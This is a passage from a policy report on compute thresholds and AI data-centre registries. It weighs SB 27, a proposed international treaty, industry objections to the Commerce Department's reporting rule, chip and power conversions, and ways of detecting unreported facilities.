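A facility registry could help detect a simpler form of cheating. Suppose a company's report covers 100,000 identical chips, 15,000 of them used for research, but omits a site where another 20,000 are used for research. Its reported share is 15 per cent and its true share is 29 per cent. SB 27 asks only for shares, so the report would not reveal the omission. An official with a reliable list of the company's data centres could at least notice that the total was too small.

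### An international agreement

Lifland and colleagues see SB 27 partly as a way to gain time for an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, proposed one such agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of SB 27's threshold for a frontier model. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance.

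The rules for reporting hardware would be just as strict. Each government would have to find every cluster in its territory with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, declare its location and chips, and keep those chips in facilities that the coalition could monitor. The American drafts of 2023 and 2024 set their threshold about 3,000 times higher. The treaty's threshold is low because unreported clusters could otherwise be used to break the limit on training. At 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but 1,600 could do it in about a week.

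Declarations come first because every later check depends on them. Inspectors cannot tell whether they are watching all of a country's chips unless they know how many it has. Once the country has declared its chips, inspectors can compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records, visit the sites, and then try to establish what the chips are being used for. A declaration also makes cheating easier to prove. An undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not need to show that anyone had trained a forbidden model on it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country likewise declares its weapons within 30 days of joining, and inspectors then verify the declaration.

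A treaty limit on the size of training runs would avoid some of SB 27's difficulties. The limit would be an absolute number of operations, so a country could not raise its allowance by buying more chips, and nobody would have to decide what percentage of the work was research. But it would still require a standard way of counting operations, and it would cover far more owners, including universities and ordinary companies with a few servers full of AI chips.

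According to the proposal, its measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but advances in AI methods could make them less effective. The proposal also acknowledges that the political will for them does not yet exist.

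## The case against mandatory compute reporting

Companies and advocacy groups made most of the case against compute reporting in October 2024, in comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, accepted in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that data on the AI industry would help the government, but thought compute was the wrong trigger for a report.

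Three trade associations wanted fewer reports and better protection for the information in them: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group that campaigns against emergency powers, was the only one of these four critics to ask the Bureau to withdraw the rule. Other commenters wanted more reporting, such as Chaudhry, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute that companies should report more about their safety testing.

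### Compute as a measure of danger

The Center argued that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little threat, while better models trained with less could be far more dangerous. It wanted the Bureau to select models by performance, as draft guidance from the government's own AI Safety Institute had recommended in July 2024.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which the Center cited as evidence, was the first full statement of this objection. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which also published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay. Hooker calls the thresholds short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rather than another number.

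Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers whose count measures a model's size) rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. These comparisons weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they appear to, because training a small model on much more text can take as much computation as training a large one.

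Several developments weaken the link between training compute and ability. Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. After the main training run, developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. They can also "distil" a strong model by training a small one on its answers, and the small model's operation count then leaves out the operations used to train the strong one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends thresholds, accepts that improvements after the main run can be worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute.

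A trained model can also use more compute on each question, by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and choosing the best. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. The effect has limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it. Counting this compute towards the threshold would not be simple, because whether a model crossed it would then depend on how people used the model. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold as one possible solution.

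Finally, developers might spread training over several sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raises this objection to proposals for data centres to check their customers, because those proposals also used compute thresholds to decide which customers to check.

The table compares how these developments affect a threshold for training runs and a threshold for the capacity of a site.

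| Development | Threshold for a training run | Threshold for a site |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | A dangerous model may fall below it | A site too small to list may be able to train one |
| Reinforcement learning | Missed if the law counts only the main run | Little effect, since it needs chips too |
| Distillation | Misses the work done by the teacher | The teacher's site is probably large, but the student's may not be |
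| Longer computation on each question | Missed | Little effect at large sites |
| Training spread over several sites | Operations are harder to add up | Missed if every site is below the threshold |

Most of Hooker's argument therefore applies to laws that decide which models to regulate. It matters less for a registry of sites. Heim and Koessler note that the 2023 order's cluster threshold covered equipment for running models as well as training them. Better algorithms are a problem for any registry that lists only sites above a minimum size, because they keep making the unlisted sites more useful.

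A company could avoid reporting a large amount of compute by spreading it over several sites. Ten sites, each with a capacity of 0.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, would all fall below the threshold in S.5616. Linked together, at 50 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days. A law could prevent this by applying the threshold to the combined capacity of all the sites that one company owns or rents.

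### Thresholds as a filter

Heim and Koessler answer Hooker by arguing that a compute threshold can serve as a first filter without measuring risk. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy". They would use it only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the precautions.

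The European Union's Digital Services Act also uses a size threshold, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society. A platform of that size may be harmless, but the number of users is easy to check and identifies the companies worth examining. Compute has similar advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's code.

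Performance, the Center's alternative, becomes known only after training. It also can't trigger a facility report, because data centres don't have test scores. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a yearly ranking, in which the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures receive extra scrutiny. This might be a better filter, but it could require more reporting than fixed thresholds do, because regulators would need information about many other models to identify the top ones.

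The filter argument is convincing for reports and much less so for restrictions, a distinction that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also makes. A developer whose harmless model meets a registration threshold does some unnecessary paperwork, but a rule that stops companies from releasing models needs a careful comparison of costs and benefits. This defence addresses harmless models that a threshold includes by mistake, but leaving out a dangerous model is more worrying. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. Regulators would then get an early look at a new ability, but they might still miss smaller models that acquire it later.

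Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run is also out of date. They reasoned that later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the run's compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of how developers train leading models, so leaving it out would now be a mistake. The Bureau's draft avoided this mistake because its definition of training included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

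Companies can also design models to avoid a threshold. Hooker notes that a developer could escape the 2023 order's lower limit for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the total. Hooker also notes that the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that limit sixfold but was not clearly more dangerous than earlier models.

### More models above the thresholds

Fixed thresholds include more models every year. When the Bureau proposed its rule, "all or virtually all" models in use were below 10²⁶ operations, according to the Federal Register. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), using Epoch AI's data, reported that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and two exceeded 10²⁶. These counts are estimates. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored as well as those it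 already knew to be above 10²⁵.

The numbers are almost certainly much higher now, because training compute grows so fast. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (90 per cent range: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90 per cent range: 45 to 148). The database they used covers only notable models, so the true totals could be higher.

A regulator could respond by raising the threshold, which Epoch AI says it will have to do unless it can cope with a large number of models. The EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, allows that figure to be changed but has no formula for changing it automatically, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The workload would be much steadier with a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which Kumar and Manning found would include a median of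 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

The same method could work for sites. A threshold at a tenth of Abilene's capacity, for example, would be about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, twice the figure in the American drafts. The regulator would have to publish the number every year, since owners can't be sure how large the largest cluster is. But raising the threshold would exempt sites that still had all their capacity and were becoming more useful as algorithms improved. If each report takes only a few hours, it makes more sense to leave the threshold where it is and accept a longer list of sites.

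### A target for spies and saboteurs

The trade associations worried about the security of the reports. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", yet its draft told companies to send their notices by email. SIIA objected that if a company emails an encrypted file and then emails the password, anyone who breaks into the inbox can read the file. It cited recent breaches of government-held information and suggested a secure portal, possibly modelled on one that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software companies' security declarations. It also wanted the Bureau to store the reports in an isolated system and collect only what national defence required.

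All three associations raised the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the reports to be exempt, and SIIA asked the Bureau to say whether they would be. The Defense Production Act's secrecy rule already gave companies considerable protection against disclosure, but it would not have protected the reports from hackers.

One reply is that foreign intelligence services don't need a registry to find the largest sites. The Abilene site's location, user and approximate computing power are already public. A registry would still be worth stealing, because a single breach would expose confirmed information about every site, including any that outsiders had missed.

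The damage a breach could do depends on which fields are collected. The draft required the Bureau to ask how companies protected their model weights, which would help someone planning to steal them. A list of facilities doesn't need this information. The two fields in S.5616, location and owner, would be much less useful to an attacker, though they could still expose a site whose owner had kept it secret. Senator Warner's data-centre bill would publish details of each site's power contracts and backup generators, which could help a saboteur. A secure portal would not reduce that risk, because the details would be public.

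Security is an objection to every central registry, but it is a better reason to limit the data collected than to collect none. Infrastructure providers could keep customer records themselves, as Heim and colleagues proposed, until officials had a legal reason to ask for them.

### Whether the Defense Production Act is enough

Several critics thought a law from the Korean War could not support permanent reporting in peacetime. At a 2024 House hearing, a speaker from South Carolina argued that the country was not at war and that AI, if an emergency at all, was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". The speaker also said that the attorneys general of 20 states had written to the Commerce Secretary to argue that the reporting regime lacked legal authority. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation also denied that AI was an emergency that justified the rule.

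In testimony to the House, Chilson (2024) accepted that the President had authority for many of the order's information-gathering efforts, but called the duties it placed on private companies a misuse of the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, noted that concerns about discrimination and job losses had helped to drive the order, although the order relied on a national defence law. In *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

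The Defense Production Act's power to gather information does not depend on a war, so the argument about peacetime is weaker than it sounds. According to Lawfare, the executive order used this power, in Title VII, and not the power to direct private industry in Title I. The Act lets the President require reports and inspect premises to administer it, including for studies of whether industry can support the national defence. It defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security and space.

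The Bureau also has a long history of such studies, which its head, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, cited in defence of the rule (Baker Botts, *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, 2024). These studies are not limited to emergencies. In November 2026 the Bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on the barriers to industrial 3D printing (Newsroom America).

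A better objection is that the draft rule went far beyond an industrial survey by requiring reports every quarter, with no end date, on how a model performed in safety tests. The Bureau's argument from military need is plausible, but it could justify questions about almost any technology the armed forces buy. A count of large clusters would be easier to defend, because industrial surveys normally measure what an industry can produce. The questions about models, which made up most of the draft, were therefore its weakest part legally.

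No court appears to have decided the matter before President Trump revoked the order. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, had treated it as an open question. The objection applies only to a registry based on the Defense Production Act. Congress could avoid it by passing a statute such as S.5616. A permanent registry would need such a statute anyway, because the Act expires unless Congress keeps extending it, and the extension Lawfare describes ran to September 2026.

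### Cost, trade secrets and smaller firms

CCIA wrote that the Bureau's estimate of about 330 hours a year per company "vastly underestimates" the work, and the Chamber reached a similar conclusion after surveying its members. The Chamber said a report would involve lawyers and the staff who run the clusters, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand for computing.

The associations may well be right, but none offered its own figure. Even if the work took ten times as long as the Bureau expected, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, a small expense for a company that can afford a cluster of this size.

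Most of the reporting work would come from questions about models. A list of addresses and owners should take even less time than the roughly nine hours expected for the federal energy survey. Asking companies about their plans would add work, because a cloud company may not know six months ahead how many chips its customers will want.

The associations asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Annual reports would be enough for a list of sites, as long as owners reported new sites promptly, but they would be too slow for training runs. At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster that only just met the Bureau's threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, so a company could start and finish a run that large long before the next report was due.

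One of the industry's requests would have improved the registry. All three associations said it was unclear whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA proposed that an owner with nothing new to report should confirm that the cluster was still in operation. This would take little time and keep unchanged clusters on the list, which the draft apparently did not do.

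SIIA also warned that the questions were so broad that officials might receive more information than they could use. This is fair criticism of the draft, which let the Bureau add almost any question about safety or national security.

Companies had more reason to worry about trade secrets. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation said the rule would put proprietary information at risk, and test results or plans for new clusters could help a competitor. A data centre's address is hard to keep secret once construction starts, but its chip count and customers may still be secret, and a rival could use them to estimate when a developer's next model might be ready. The regulator should protect these details more strongly than an address and ask for them only if it has a specific use for them.

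SIIA feared that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups. The Bureau certified that the rule would not significantly affect small firms, meaning those with annual revenue of at most $47 million. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, so even the largest of these firms would have to spend more than a year's revenue on one run. But if chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, the cost would have fallen to around $35 million by 2026, and a fixed threshold would slowly come to cover smaller companies. The threshold for clusters gives small firms more protection, since 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100 chips even at 8-bit precision.

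The Center for Data Innovation separately argued that the draft's required questions about who owned and possessed a model's weights may have no clear answer when volunteers in several countries develop an open-source model together. The questions are even harder to answer once anyone can download the model. The Bureau could have solved this by placing the duty on whoever carried out the training run. A facility registry avoids the problem because the chips used to train an open model still have an owner.

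### Whether companies would build abroad

SIIA warned that quarterly reporting could cause American innovation to fall behind in a competitive global market. Like the other two associations, it did not name a company that would build its next data centre abroad to avoid the reports. Such a move would make little sense, because companies choose sites mainly for their power supply, land and cost, and a few hundred hours of paperwork hardly matters in a project worth billions of dollars.

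Moving a cluster abroad might not even exempt a company from reporting, because the Bureau's draft also covered American companies' foreign branches. However, the draft did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so an American company could apparently have avoided reporting a foreign cluster by placing it in such a subsidiary instead of a branch. A future law could close this gap by covering every company that an American firm controls. Rules tied to location, such as most energy reporting, cannot cover data centres abroad in this way, but a grid operator does not have to manage the demand from data centres in other countries.

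Relocation is a more serious concern when a report can lead to restrictions. A company that might have to stop profitable research under a cap like SB 27's has far more to gain from moving than one that only has to fill in a form. Kumar and Manning suggest that thresholds could also make companies less willing to release covered models in a market that regulates them. Opponents can reasonably reply that a registry makes such restrictions easier to introduce later, which is one reason its supporters want it.

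SIIA proposed that the Bureau align its requirements with those of other countries, so that companies would not have to prepare several versions of the same report. A good first step would be for countries to agree on the numerical precision at which to measure capacity, since the same cluster could otherwise be above a threshold in one country and below it in another.

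## What a regulator can infer from a facility report

A cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second, the threshold in the American drafts, may contain 100,000 AI chips or fewer than 3,000, depending on the chip model and the precision at which the company measures the cluster's speed. Simple division gives the possible chip counts and the time the cluster would need to train a model above the drafts' other threshold, 10²⁶ operations.

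### From a capacity threshold to chips and days

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume sparsity, so Epoch AI halves them to get the rate for ordinary training. That leaves about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. At 16 bits, the threshold therefore corresponds to this many chips:

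10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000

At 8 bits, 50,000 are enough. If a company used all 100,000 H100s for one training run at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

A newer chip changes the count a great deal. NVIDIA now sells the Rubin, which performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, all without sparsity. A company would need 25,000 Rubins to reach the threshold at 16 bits, about 5,700 at 8 bits and about 2,900 at 4 bits. Rubins come in racks of 72, so 40 racks could be enough at 4 bits.

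The 40 per cent is the weakest input in this calculation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for a recent training run on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a better result, 368 trillion operations per second per chip on 1,024 H100s, but in a benchmark where the engineers forced the work to spread evenly across the model. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 per cent when it estimates the cost of training runs.

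At 21 per cent utilisation, the 100,000 H100s would need 55 days instead of 29, and at 15 per cent, 77 days. A regulator should therefore assume the work would take one to three months.

Utilisation also depends on the numerical precision at which the chip's peak performance is quoted. The Megatron benchmark used 8-bit training and reached 37 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak, or 19 per cent of its 8-bit peak. An official who applied the higher percentage to the higher peak would overestimate the cluster's output by a factor of two. At the benchmark's speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 31 days and 50,000 would take 63 days, but a company could describe either cluster as having 10²⁰ FLOP/s by quoting the 16-bit peak for the larger one and the 8-bit peak for the smaller.

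A 16-bit capacity figure also does not set an upper limit on what a newer cluster can do. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100 per cent when developers train at 4 bits. A safe upper limit for Rubin chips has to use the 4-bit peak, which is almost nine times the 16-bit one. The 8-bit peak is the best single choice for a realistic estimate, because Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8 bits.

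### From megawatts to chips

Congressional energy bills set their thresholds in megawatts. Senator Durbin's and Senator Warner's bills start at 25 megawatts, and the Barragán–Beyer bill covers AI data centres above 50, according to Broadband Breakfast. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, an official needs to know how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling.

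An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI has multiplied this by 1.82 to include the other computing equipment in H100 systems, and cites an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in 2023. Together these give about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so 1.4 is a reasonable round figure for an efficient site, but it may be too low for a threshold based on peak demand. Epoch AI's factors for peak operation, which it took mainly from newer NVIDIA systems, come to 2.44 times a chip's own power, which is 1.7 kilowatts for an H100.

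If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, 25 megawatts can supply about 18,000 of them. Their combined 16-bit capacity is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a fifth of the threshold in the AI drafts. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five and a half months. If each chip needs 1.7 kilowatts, the number falls to 14,600 and the run would take about 200 days.

Lower utilisation matters more here than it did for the larger cluster. At 21 per cent, the 18,000 chips would need more than ten months to finish the run. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. To finish within nine months, this site would need about 24 per cent utilisation. A regulator could not rule out a longer run, but most developers would prefer a bigger cluster.

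The order of the two kinds of threshold reverses with Rubin chips. NVIDIA says 40,000 of them fit in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. The table applies these figures to both chips.

| Chip and precision | Chips needed for 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Power needed | Capacity of a 25 MW site (FLOP/s) | Capacity of a 50 MW site (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 100,000 | 140 MW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
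| H100, 8-bit | 50,000 | 70 MW | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 63 MW | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 14 MW | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2,900 | 7 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 × 10²⁰ |

A 25-megawatt site full of H100s would have to report only under the energy bills, while a 14-megawatt site full of Rubins, measured at 8 bits, would have to report only under the AI drafts. The Rubin estimate assumes 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the manufacturer's figure for its own data-centre design. Real sites may use more, but even at 4 kilowatts per chip the Rubin site would stay below 25 megawatts.

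Each new generation of chips therefore makes a threshold in operations per second apply to smaller buildings, and lets sites below a threshold in megawatts do more computation without reporting. A law that required a report from any AI site above either 25 megawatts or 10²⁰ operations per second would cover both examples.

### What each field adds

A site with 100,000 H100s and a peak demand of 140 megawatts shows how much an official could learn from each field in a facility report.

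S.5616 requires a facility report to give only the site's location and owner. Because only sites above the threshold have to report, a regulator can also infer that the site can perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and so could probably train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations within three months. But the site might only serve users.

Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate would add peak power demand, monthly electricity use and yearly average PUE to facility reports. A peak of 140 megawatts could come from 100,000 H100s, from 56,000 Rubins with about five times the total computing capacity at 8-bit precision, or from a site with hardly any AI chips. Epoch AI narrows the range by looking at which chips a company was buying shortly before a site opened, and a regulator could do the same if the report included an opening date.

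The monthly figures show roughly how busy the site is. If it used 80,600 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, its average demand was 112 megawatts, or 80 per cent of the peak. That is about what 80,000 H100s would use. If all of them were training at 40 per cent utilisation, they could have performed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that month. The estimate is rough, since idle chips also use electricity and the meter does not show whether the active ones were training.

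The field for **number and type of chips** removes the fivefold uncertainty about capacity. It also lets the official calculate capacity at any precision, so the law would not have to choose one. At their 8-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If a developer said it had used more compute than that to train a model there in a month, either the statement would be false or the report would have left out some chips.

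Details of the networking would show whether the chips could work together on one large run. They would not show who was using them.

**Customers.** Rental deals are often secret, according to Epoch AI, and several companies may share one site, as they do at Colossus 2. If four customers each rented a quarter of the example site, each would need 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while a single customer renting the whole site would need 29. A report that names customers is therefore much more useful if it also gives the number of chips each one rents.

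Names would also help a regulator avoid false alarms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Many AI chips therefore serve users other than the leading developers. The leading developers' share is probably higher at the largest sites, but a site's size alone is weak evidence that one of them is training a model there.

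**Share of compute by purpose.** Suppose a single developer rents the whole site and reports that half its compute there goes to research and half to serving users. A single run could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, but only if it used the entire research half. That is probably unusual, since Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most R&D compute spending goes to other work, such as experiments. Over a year, the research half would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reported share would be 50 per cent whether the developer used this for one run or for 600 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

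**Records of single runs.** A regulator can use a log of the chips and hours used in each run to tell large runs from small ones. A run on 40,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, for example, would use about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each entry also named the model, the regulator could add up the compute from runs that the developer had split between sites or months.

Even this log would leave some doubt about the number of operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run with 711 hours of data from 6,144 GPUs, about 4.4 million GPU-hours. The engineers normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit operations, but used only 16-bit while they looked for faults, so the chips' peak speed changed during the run. The paper calculates an effective peak from the share of operations at each precision. For a Rubin GPU that did half its operations at 16 bits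 and half at 4, the effective peak would be 7.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is much closer to the 16-bit peak than the 4-bit peak because the 16-bit operations take most of the time.

A log should include the numerical precision, or the developer's count of operations and an explanation of how it was made. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts only the operations that the model requires and leaves out calculations that the chips repeat, so a counter on the chips would give a higher total for the same run.

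### Sites, owners and users

Developers may increasingly use several sites for one training run. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, a larger run will need more chips, and one way to get them is to spread the work across clusters. Reports on individual sites would not show that the sites were working together.

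A reporting law also has to define what counts as one site. A bill in the U.S. Congress counts a facility as a data centre if it is behind a single grid connection and has a peak demand above 50 megawatts. Under that test alone, an owner could turn an 80-megawatt campus into two exempt facilities by giving each half its own connection. The bill also covers groups of facilities, which could prevent this.

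Adding up the same machines by site, by owner or by user can give very different results. Suppose company A owns one site with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and company B owns three with 0.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s each. A developer, C, owns no data centres but rents half of A's site and all three of B's.

| Registry | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Sites above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | A's site, with 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Owners, with all their sites added together | B with 2.4 × 10²⁰ and A with 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
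| Users, with everything they own or rent | C with 3.0 × 10²⁰ and A's other customers with 0.6 × 10²⁰ |

C has by far the most computing power, but it appears only in the registry of users. This problem is realistic, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that some leading developers mainly rent their computing power. Someone who wants to protect buildings or plan power lines needs the registry of sites, but the registry of users is much better for early warning of a large training run.

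The American drafts would not have produced a full registry of owners either. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required B to report only if fast enough links connected its three sites, and S.5616 would not have required it to report at all.

Collecting reports from both owners and users creates a risk of double counting. C would report machines that A and B had already reported, and an official who added the reports together would get 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s instead of 3.6 × 10²⁰. Giving each site an identification number and requiring every company to use it in its report would prevent this.

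### A registry built from public sources

Richardson and colleagues' data on 775 projects outside the United States show how much information a registry can collect without the power to demand it. In 2024 the researchers used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for projects in 193 countries, and found them in 123. They searched by hand where the tool gave no clear result. They recorded 26 variables for each project, used a program to extract more from the same web pages, and reviewed all the data themselves.

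The variables include the country, the year of the announcement, the type of project, public or private ownership, the intended use, the investment, any setbacks and the number of GPUs. Richardson and colleagues could not find exact figures on GPUs or computing capacity for most projects, so public sources often lacked the data that matter most for the calculations above. In every AI project for which chip information was available, the chips included GPUs designed in the United States.

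The researchers used investment, which totalled $360 billion, instead of capacity. Investment is a poor substitute for capacity when comparing individual sites. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt for an AI data centre, $1 billion pays for about 33 megawatts. A site of that size would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 8 bits if filled with H100s, or about 2.3 × 10²⁰ if filled with Rubins. In addition, many of the projects are ordinary data centres, which may have few AI chips or none. Investment is more useful for comparing large groups of projects, where some of these differences may cancel out.

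The table, from the appendix by Richardson and colleagues, gives the operators' nationality. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. The Chinese figures include projects inside China. In all other cases, "domestic" means companies from the host country.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
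|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

A regulator that counted only buildings would underestimate the American share, because American companies operate many of the most expensive projects. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment that the researchers could link to an operator, and Chinese companies did so in eight.

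Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of the investment. That figure appears to include Chinese companies' projects in China, which are domestic. Chinese companies' projects outside China make up 1 per cent of the total, so the foreign share is closer to half. The correction is small, but it shows that readers of a registry can misjudge foreign involvement if they don't compare each operator's nationality with the project's location.

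Unidentified operators are a bigger problem. The researchers estimate that the American government could claim authority over 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They reach this figure by adding the 54 per cent located in the United States to 48 per cent of the rest, counting every unidentified operator as non-American. If all of them were American, the total would be 93 per cent. The 54 per cent figure comes from a market survey of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that big cloud companies run, so it may not hold for all computing.

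Some of the gaps arose because the researchers asked Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that suits government-backed schemes better than ordinary commercial data centres. Some governments also deliberately report less than they have, and the researchers think this affects their data on China in particular. One entry can cover a campus with several buildings, so the total of 775 projects is not a count of individual sites.

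Some operators may be missing because the list includes planned projects, and companies often announce a project before choosing who will run it. About 12 per cent of the projects had met serious setbacks such as delays or cancellations, so an official could not treat the total investment as working capacity. A mandatory registry could avoid this problem by requiring an opening date and a yearly update for each project.

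## Whether unreported facilities would be found

An owner may leave a whole facility out of a registry or understate a facility's capacity. Researchers with no legal powers already find very large AI data centres from public sources, so an owner would struggle to hide one of those by not reporting it. Small sites and exact chip counts are much harder to check from outside.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centres gives the best idea of what outsiders can find. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually hear of a site from an announcement, a news story or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. In one case they knew only that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident,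 as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Checking a known address is therefore cheap, but one set of images covering Texas would cost more than $10 million even at $15 per square kilometre. The Federation of American Scientists considers images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

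Satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unreported facilities. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steelwork appears to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a regulator could check a reported opening date in the same way.

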